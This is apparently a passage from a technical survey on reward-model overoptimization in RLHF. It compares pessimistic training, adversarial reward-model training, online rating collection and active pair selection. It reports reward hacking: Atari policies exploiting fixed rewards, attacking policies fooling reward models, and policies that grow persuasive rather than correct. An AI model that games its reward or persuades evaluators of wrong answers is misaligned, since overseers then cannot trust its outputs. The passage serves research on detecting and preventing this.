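A policy trained directly on comparisons, as in DPO, can also be made pessimistic. Earlier methods with theoretical guarantees required the distribution that produced the rated responses, or a policy close to it, but these are often unavailable. For example, the UltraFeedback dataset contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities other developers can't obtain.

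PEPO, a method from Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, avoids this requirement. It splits the comparisons into separate subsets, trains one policy on each with a slightly cautious version of the DPO loss, and combines the policies through their lowest probabilities. Leaving out a correction for differences in scale between the policies, two of them would combine like this:

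| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Lower of the two | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83% |
| B | 45% | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| C | 5% | 45% | 5% | 8% |

Averaging the policies would leave B and C with 25% each. Taking the minimum instead favors A, the response likely under both policies. This resembles the minimum rule for ensembles of reward models, but is applied to the rewards that the policies imply.

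Nobody can list every possible response to rescale the minimums, so PEPO draws a response from one policy and accepts it with probability equal to the minimum divided by the probability that policy gave it. In the example, policy 1 proposes B 45% of the time, and PEPO accepts it one time in nine. The lowest probabilities add up to 60%, so it takes 1.7 draws on average to get an accepted response. It takes more draws when the policies disagree more. Barla and colleagues suggest that a system could decline to answer if PEPO accepts no response within a set number of draws. For their main experiments, they used a faster approximation that takes the minimum at each token.

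They trained on UltraFeedback and measured how often the trained model beat the initial model on AlpacaEval 2, a set of instructions for chatbots. DPO's win rate rose in the first few passes through the data and then dropped. PEPO's rose and stabilized with enough policies, which meant three for Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. With more than two, the 7-billion-parameter models did worse because each policy learned from less data.

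The table gives win rates at each method's best point in training. The other two methods are earlier pessimistic versions of DPO.

| Initial model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

PEPO's guarantee uses an exact measure of single-policy coverage. For one prompt, it is the sum over responses of

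(comparison policy's probability)² / (probability in the data).

If the comparison policy always gives the same answer, and that answer makes up 10% of the data, the coverage number is 10. If it makes up 0.1%, the number is 1,000, and the guarantee requires 100 times as many comparisons. A guarantee based on all-policy coverage would depend on the rarest response, even if no sensible policy would give it.

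This guarantee applies only to a finite table of prompts and responses, in which learning about one response gives no information about another. The data it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which is enormous for language. The guarantee therefore can't explain PEPO's results with real language models, which must generalize between responses. Barla and colleagues list a version for general policies and unknown data as an open problem.

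### Training the reward to be low where a policy would go

The methods so far subtract a penalty from a finished reward or combine finished policies. Another approach finds the outputs that optimization would favor and lowers their reward while the reward model is still being trained. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) develops a version for design problems, such as finding a better protein sequence or robot shape from past measurements. These problems use measured values instead of human ratings, but here too an optimizer easily finds designs that the model overrates.

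Their training loss is

½ × average squared error on the data + α × (average prediction for optimized designs − average prediction for designs in the data).

The method produces the optimized designs by starting from designs in the data and changing them in 50 small steps, each of which raises the current model's prediction. Training lowers the predictions for these optimized designs and raises them for the designs in the data. The final search also takes 50 steps, so it should stay within the region where training has made the predictions conservative.

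If α is too small, the model still overrates some designs, and if it is too large, the optimizer never moves beyond designs like those in the data. Trabucco and colleagues adjust α automatically so that the average prediction for optimized designs exceeds the average for the data by at most a fixed amount. Their method was the best on four of seven tasks and scored 1.16 times as high as the best earlier method overall.

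Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, apply the same principle to language models. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimize

(average score of its own best-of-n responses − average score of the reference policy's responses) + weight × prediction loss on the ratings.

At each step, PET selects the responses that the current reward model scores highest out of n, then trains the model to lower their scores relative to those of the reference policy's responses. The prediction loss keeps the model consistent with the ratings. No other way of choosing among the same n draws gives a higher average score, so PET doesn't need to train a second network as an adversary.

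In the earlier example about detail in answers, the functions x and 2x − x² rank all the rated answers, which have x between 0 and 1, in the same order. Suppose the reference policy's answers average 0.5 under the first function and 0.75 under the second, and best-of-n can find answers with x up to 3. The highest score it can find is then 3 under the first function, a gain of 2.5, and 1 under the second, a gain of 0.25. If the two functions fit the ratings about equally well, PET selects the second because its gain is smaller, and a policy trained on it stops at x = 1.

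On summaries of Reddit posts, PET raised best-of-n's win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues then trained a policy with PPO on the pessimistic reward and no KL penalty. This policy moved far from the reference policy but performed about as well as, or better than, leading alternatives such as DPO, so a large KL divergence is not always a sign of overoptimization.

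Adversarial training is more selective. Adv-RM, a method from Bukharin and colleagues, finds responses that large reward models overrate and uses them to correct those models. It trains an attacking policy to earn a high score from the target reward model and a low score from a second one. It keeps responses that score above the reference policy's average on the target model and for which the two models' scores differ unusually widely. Each becomes the rejected response in a new training pair, with an ordinary response of above-average score as the preferred one.

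The method adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Policies could then train against the new reward model for three times as many steps without visible overoptimization. The whole process takes about three times as much compute as standard training.

PET lowers the score of whatever response best-of-n selects, even when that response really is the best of the n. Adv-RM lowers a response's score only if a second model strongly disagrees with the first, so an unfamiliar response that both models rate highly can keep its score, but so can a bad response that both overrate. The new labels are assigned without human judgment and some may be wrong, although the attacks on leading reward models succeeded more than 80% of the time.

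Bukharin and colleagues also give a reason to use disagreement to find extreme errors rather than subtract it from every score. They measured the correlation between a gold score and a signal based on the difference between two models' scores. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for responses from the attacking policy. A penalty based on this signal would therefore mostly add noise to the scores of ordinary responses.

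### What caution gives up

The main objection to all these methods is that a response can be unfamiliar because it is better than anything in the data. In Breakout, the policy that cleared the top rows of bricks had the lowest bound for this reason. In the detail example, PET would stop the policy at x = 1 even if the true reward were x, so that an answer at x = 3 would be three times as good.

The two responses in the lower-confidence-bound example show how much reward a policy can lose by avoiding unfamiliar responses. The unfamiliar one has an estimated reward of 2.5 and a penalty of 3, so its true reward could be anywhere from −0.5 to 5.5. A policy that maximizes the lower bound rejects it for a familiar response worth 1.0. If all values in that range were equally likely, the unfamiliar response would be better three times out of four, and its reward would be 1.5 points higher on average.

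Defenders of pessimism reply that if the data cover a policy well, the pessimistic choice is guaranteed to be nearly as good as that policy or better, so caution gives up only improvements that the ratings can't support. Treating all values between −0.5 and 5.5 as equally likely is also too generous, because optimization favors responses with inflated estimates. When two actions have nearly equal estimates but one is far more uncertain, as in an example from Barla and colleagues, choosing the safer one gives up very little estimated reward.

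The reply is sound, but how much improvement it allows depends on what "covered" means. Under the linear model of Zhu and colleagues, the best action was covered even though nobody had rated it, so a pessimistic policy could do better than every rated example. PEPO's table treats each response separately, so a response that the data could never contain is not covered. Neural networks fall between these cases, and the guarantees don't establish where. They also don't hold if the features are wrong.

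Researchers also disagree about which penalties are too cautious. Xu and colleagues argue that the KL penalty excludes good policies merely because they differ from the reference policy. Yu and colleagues similarly object that limiting how far the overall distribution of selected responses may move penalizes unusual responses even when the reward model is unlikely to misjudge them. Their own detector has a milder form of this problem because it measures novelty rather than error.

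### A claim that conservative training backfires

*Pessimism's Paradox*, from June 2026, argues that conservative training can increase overoptimization later. The experiment trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO on UltraFeedback, using three strengths of the penalty for diverging from the reference policy. It then optimized each policy against the average score of three reward models on GSM8K problems, with accuracy as the true reward.

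The paper divides the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, then subtracts the scaled accuracy from the scaled reward. It calls the difference the Goodhart gap and measures damage as the total area where the gap is positive.

| Penalty strength (β) | Measured damage | Average disagreement among the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

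The proposed explanation is that a stronger penalty makes the policy's responses less varied and pushes them into regions where the reward models are unreliable. The evidence for this is weak. With only three values of β, the damage would increase with β by chance one time in six even if β had no effect. The paper also fits a curve with three adjustable constants to the three results and uses it to recommend keeping β below about 1.08. It acknowledges that such a curve must fit three points exactly.

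The damage measure is also hard to interpret. The gap was negative for most of training, which by the paper's definition means accuracy did better than the proxy reward relative to where each started. That is the opposite of overoptimization, but the paper describes it as the proxy overestimating performance. The damage measure excludes the periods when the gap is negative.

In the run with the weakest penalty, the gap fell as low as −3 million, possibly because the formula divided by a starting value near zero. The formula adds a constant of about 0.00000012 to each denominator, so if the first accuracy measurement was zero, a later accuracy of 36% would be recorded as about 3 million. Almost any correct answer would then have made the gap hugely negative and kept the run's measured damage low. If so, this run, which had the least reported damage, is not comparable with the other two.

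Other measurements contradict the explanation. The most conservative policy's responses were the closest to the reward models' training data, with an average distance of 0.163, compared with 0.175 for the least conservative policy's. Before the second phase, the three policies had almost the same entropy (0.81 to 0.82), a measure of how varied their outputs are. The paper states that entropy falls as β rises, but the proof in its appendix reaches the opposite conclusion. The penalty in the second phase also grew with β, so the experiment can't show which phase caused any difference.

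The rise in disagreement among the reward models may deserve a larger study. But even a clear result would not count against lower confidence bounds or pessimistic reward models, because the second phase used neither and optimized the plain average of the three scores. Tien and colleagues' penalty for leaving the rated data is better evidence that caution can do harm. It made the policies worse in the feeding robot task and the other simulated tasks at every strength they tried.

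## Collecting new ratings as the policy moves

Pessimistic methods keep a policy near the behavior that people have already rated. The alternative is to collect ratings of new behavior as the policy changes. Developers train the policy for a while, sample its new behavior, have people compare the samples, retrain the reward model and repeat. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the online approach, as opposed to offline learning, which uses a dataset collected beforehand.

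In the example about detail in answers, raters had only seen answers with x between 0 and 1, so the reward could be x or 2x − x². Suppose the reward model learns x and the policy moves to x = 1.5. If the true reward is 2x − x², the new answers are worth 0.75, compared with 1 for an answer at x = 1, and new comparisons can reveal the decline. The retrained model then has data up to 1.5, so it can score an answer at 1.3 by interpolating. If the true reward is x, raters prefer the new answers and the policy can keep increasing x.

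Small steps limit the damage but make the decline harder to detect. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would choose x = 1 over x = 1.5 in only 56% of comparisons. They would choose x = 1 over x = 3 in 98% of comparisons, but by then the policy's answers are worth −3.

### Early ratings and ratings throughout training

Christiano and colleagues collected ratings while the policy trained. In Atari games, 500 of the 5,500 comparisons came from an untrained policy. The labeling rate then fell gradually to about a tenth of its initial level by the end of training. They trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels so that new behavior had enough influence on it.

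Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the labels at the start of training. The labels in this test came from the true score, so human error wasn't a factor, but the fixed reward models still did poorly. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The researchers' explanation is that the policy reaches different situations as it trains, so a reward model fitted to early play captures only part of the true reward. If ratings had continued throughout training, a rater could have preferred a clip of a winning shot to a clip of a long, repetitive volley.

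*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added expert demonstrations to the comparisons. The resulting policies beat an imitation baseline in seven of nine games, though the researchers still found some reward hacking.

### Four rounds against a gold model

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured the effect of repeated retraining on language models. In each of four rounds, a policy with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled them. A new proxy reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters learned from the labels, and PPO then optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps. The KL penalty was so weak that policies could move hundreds of nats from the reference policy.

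In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the reference policy kept positive gold scores at those distances. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Training each new proxy on all the comparisons so far worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Some of the benefit came from having more data, since by the fourth round this meant 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. But the fresh responses must have helped too, because proxies trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than first-round proxies trained on the same amount of data.

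Restarting each round from the reference policy was the most reliable choice, although it limits how far the policy can improve. When each round continued from the last policy, overoptimization carried over, and the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a mixture of the previous round's initial and final weights worked better on average but could not recover badly overoptimized runs.

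Restarting the policy may also be a reason to keep old ratings, because the policy goes through ordinary behavior again before it reaches new behavior. McKinney and colleagues' frozen rewards failed to train new policies when few of the compared clips showed that transition.

More rounds do not repair every reward, as Tien and colleagues found with their simulated robots.

### Adapting to the policy without new judgments

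New labels are expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) reuse the old ones in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They retrain the reward model at intervals and give more weight to comparisons that resemble the policy's current output. If the policy has become five times as likely to write one response in a pair and twice as likely to write the other, the pair's weight is 10. Policies trained this way outperformed policies trained with standard PPO and DPO on summaries and chatbot replies.

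The correction can help even with unlimited old ratings. If the network can't match human preferences exactly, training finds the best compromise for the reference policy's responses, but a different compromise may suit later responses better.

But reweighting cannot supply comparisons that are missing from the data. At a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference policy, a typical response from the optimized policy is about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. A pair of such responses would have a weight of nearly 500 million, and a collection of 100,000 pairs from the reference policy would almost certainly contain no such pair.

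*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, a method that gives the reward model information from inside the policy. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. R2M takes the hidden states of the policy's last layer, extracts the relevant parts with a small trainable module, and combines them with the reward model's own features. The policy's share of this combination grows during training. After each policy update, R2M adjusts only this module and the reward model's output layer, so it adds little computation.

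The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on AlpacaEval 2, with win rates adjusted for length.

| Reward model during training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% |
| Output layer updated, no hidden states | 31.0% |
| R2M | 34.5% |
| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |

The hidden states helped, and padding does not explain the gain, since responses were about 8% shorter than with the fixed reward model. The reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

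No person judged the new responses, though. For each prompt, R2M takes the responses its own reward model scored highest and lowest, and treats the higher one as preferred. The hidden states help the reward model follow changes in how the policy represents its responses, but they can't show whether people would like a kind of response that nobody has rated. If a padded answer gets the highest score in its group, the update reinforces that mistake. The accuracy test used ordinary comparisons, so it might not reveal this.

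### Choosing what to have rated

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) found that collecting labels online can greatly reduce the number needed. The researchers trained a policy with 9 billion parameters and simulated human choices with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their best method updated the policy and its reward model after every 64 labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched offline training with 200,000.

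Aouad and colleagues' limit on the gain from comparisons does not apply to the online method, because it assumes that whoever selects the pairs knows nothing about the rewards, while the online method uses information from earlier labels. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels collected online would match a billion collected offline, but this requires extrapolating the offline curve from about 200,000 labels.

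Asghari and colleagues' method never restarted the policy, unlike Wolf and colleagues' best setup. Earlier online methods had collapsed after some number of updates, and Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. Without the constant, training raises the probability of the preferred response as strongly as it lowers that of the other. The constant may prevent what happened with DPO, where probability moved to responses that nobody compared.

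To choose a pair for rating, the method draws 16 responses and uses 100 small networks on top of the reward model to predict which response in each pair a rater would prefer. It selects the pair for which predictions vary most across the networks. The table illustrates this with four networks.

| Pair | Predicted chance that the first response wins | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed winner | 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 0 |
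| Agreed tie | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 |
| Disagreement | 10%, 10%, 90%, 90% | 0.16 |

In one test, the prompt was to classify a comment as positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

Like an ensemble penalty, this rule misses errors that all the networks share. If every network overrates the same bad response, they agree that it is the better of the pair, and the pair never reaches a rater. Including some randomly chosen pairs would give raters a chance to find such errors. Christiano and colleagues had also selected pairs by disagreement, and in some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random.

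In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared several selection rules using responses from 30 language models, with another language model as the judge. For each rule, they trained both an 8-billion-parameter policy, using DPO, and a separate reward model. The table gives improvements over the untrained starting model, in percentage points.

| Pairs selected | Policy, average of four tests | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
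|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain preference | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Often two strong answers (Thompson sampling) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Largest plausible quality gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large gaps beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that pairs with large gaps give a clearer signal than pairs of similarly good answers.

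*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for labeling near-ties instead, because their outcome is hardest to predict. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if one response wins with probability p, the information a label gives about the reward gap is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a tie and about 0.01 when p is 99%. However, the reward model still learns little from a near-tie between two almost identical responses.

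The best pairs to rate probably depend on how strongly the policy will be optimized. Under strong optimization, ranking the best responses correctly matters most, which favors comparing strong responses with each other, as Zhang and colleagues did to refine their rubrics. Melikidze and colleagues did not optimize a policy against their reward models, so their results don't show which pairs best prevent overoptimization.

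The choice of rater also matters. Liu and colleagues describe a method that selects comparisons and annotators together. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends only uncertain pairs to a stronger language model. This saves effort but again depends on accurate estimates of the reward model's uncertainty.

### When ratings arrive too late or raters cannot judge

Christiano and colleagues' raters took only three to five seconds to compare two short video clips. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 of these labels cost about $36, compared with about $25 for computation. Comparing two long technical answers takes far longer, and each new round requires more labels.

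A policy can also change faster than people can rate it. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator against a fixed reward model that scored the generator's internal representation of a video. Without a term tying the generator to real videos, its output began to blur around step 15 and collapsed by step 100. Adding the term slowed the decline, but over 1,000 steps a measure of motion still fell from 68 to 28 while the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74.

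Su and colleagues therefore update the reward model ten times for every generator update, using labels that need no new human judgment. They always label a preferred real video as better than a generated one or a real video with a low rating. Frequent updates alone did not prevent collapse. In one run without a target based on real videos, the motion score fell from 90 at step 300 to 19 at step 750. The full method avoided this by training the generator to match the scores and features of preferred real videos. But once a generated video scores as high as the real one, the reward gives no further incentive to improve, so the method cannot reward videos for being better than the best examples.

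Mathematics allows faster feedback because a program can check final answers. In *Cooper* (2025), accuracy on MATH500 fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120 with a fixed reward model, but rose steadily to 58.05% when the reward model was updated alongside the policy.

Collecting new ratings quickly does not help when raters can't tell which response is better. Christiano and colleagues' method never got past the first level of Q*bert with human labels, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. If raters choose a persuasive wrong answer over a correct one 60% of the time, more ratings only measure that preference more precisely. Each round then trains the policy to be more persuasive, even if the reward model always matches the raters perfectly.

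Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too difficult for people as responses grow more complex. They suggest that an AI system could explain why one response is better and a person could check the explanation. This may make some errors easier to find, but it makes the judgment depend on what the system points out. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other, they often end up with shared blind spots instead of removing them.
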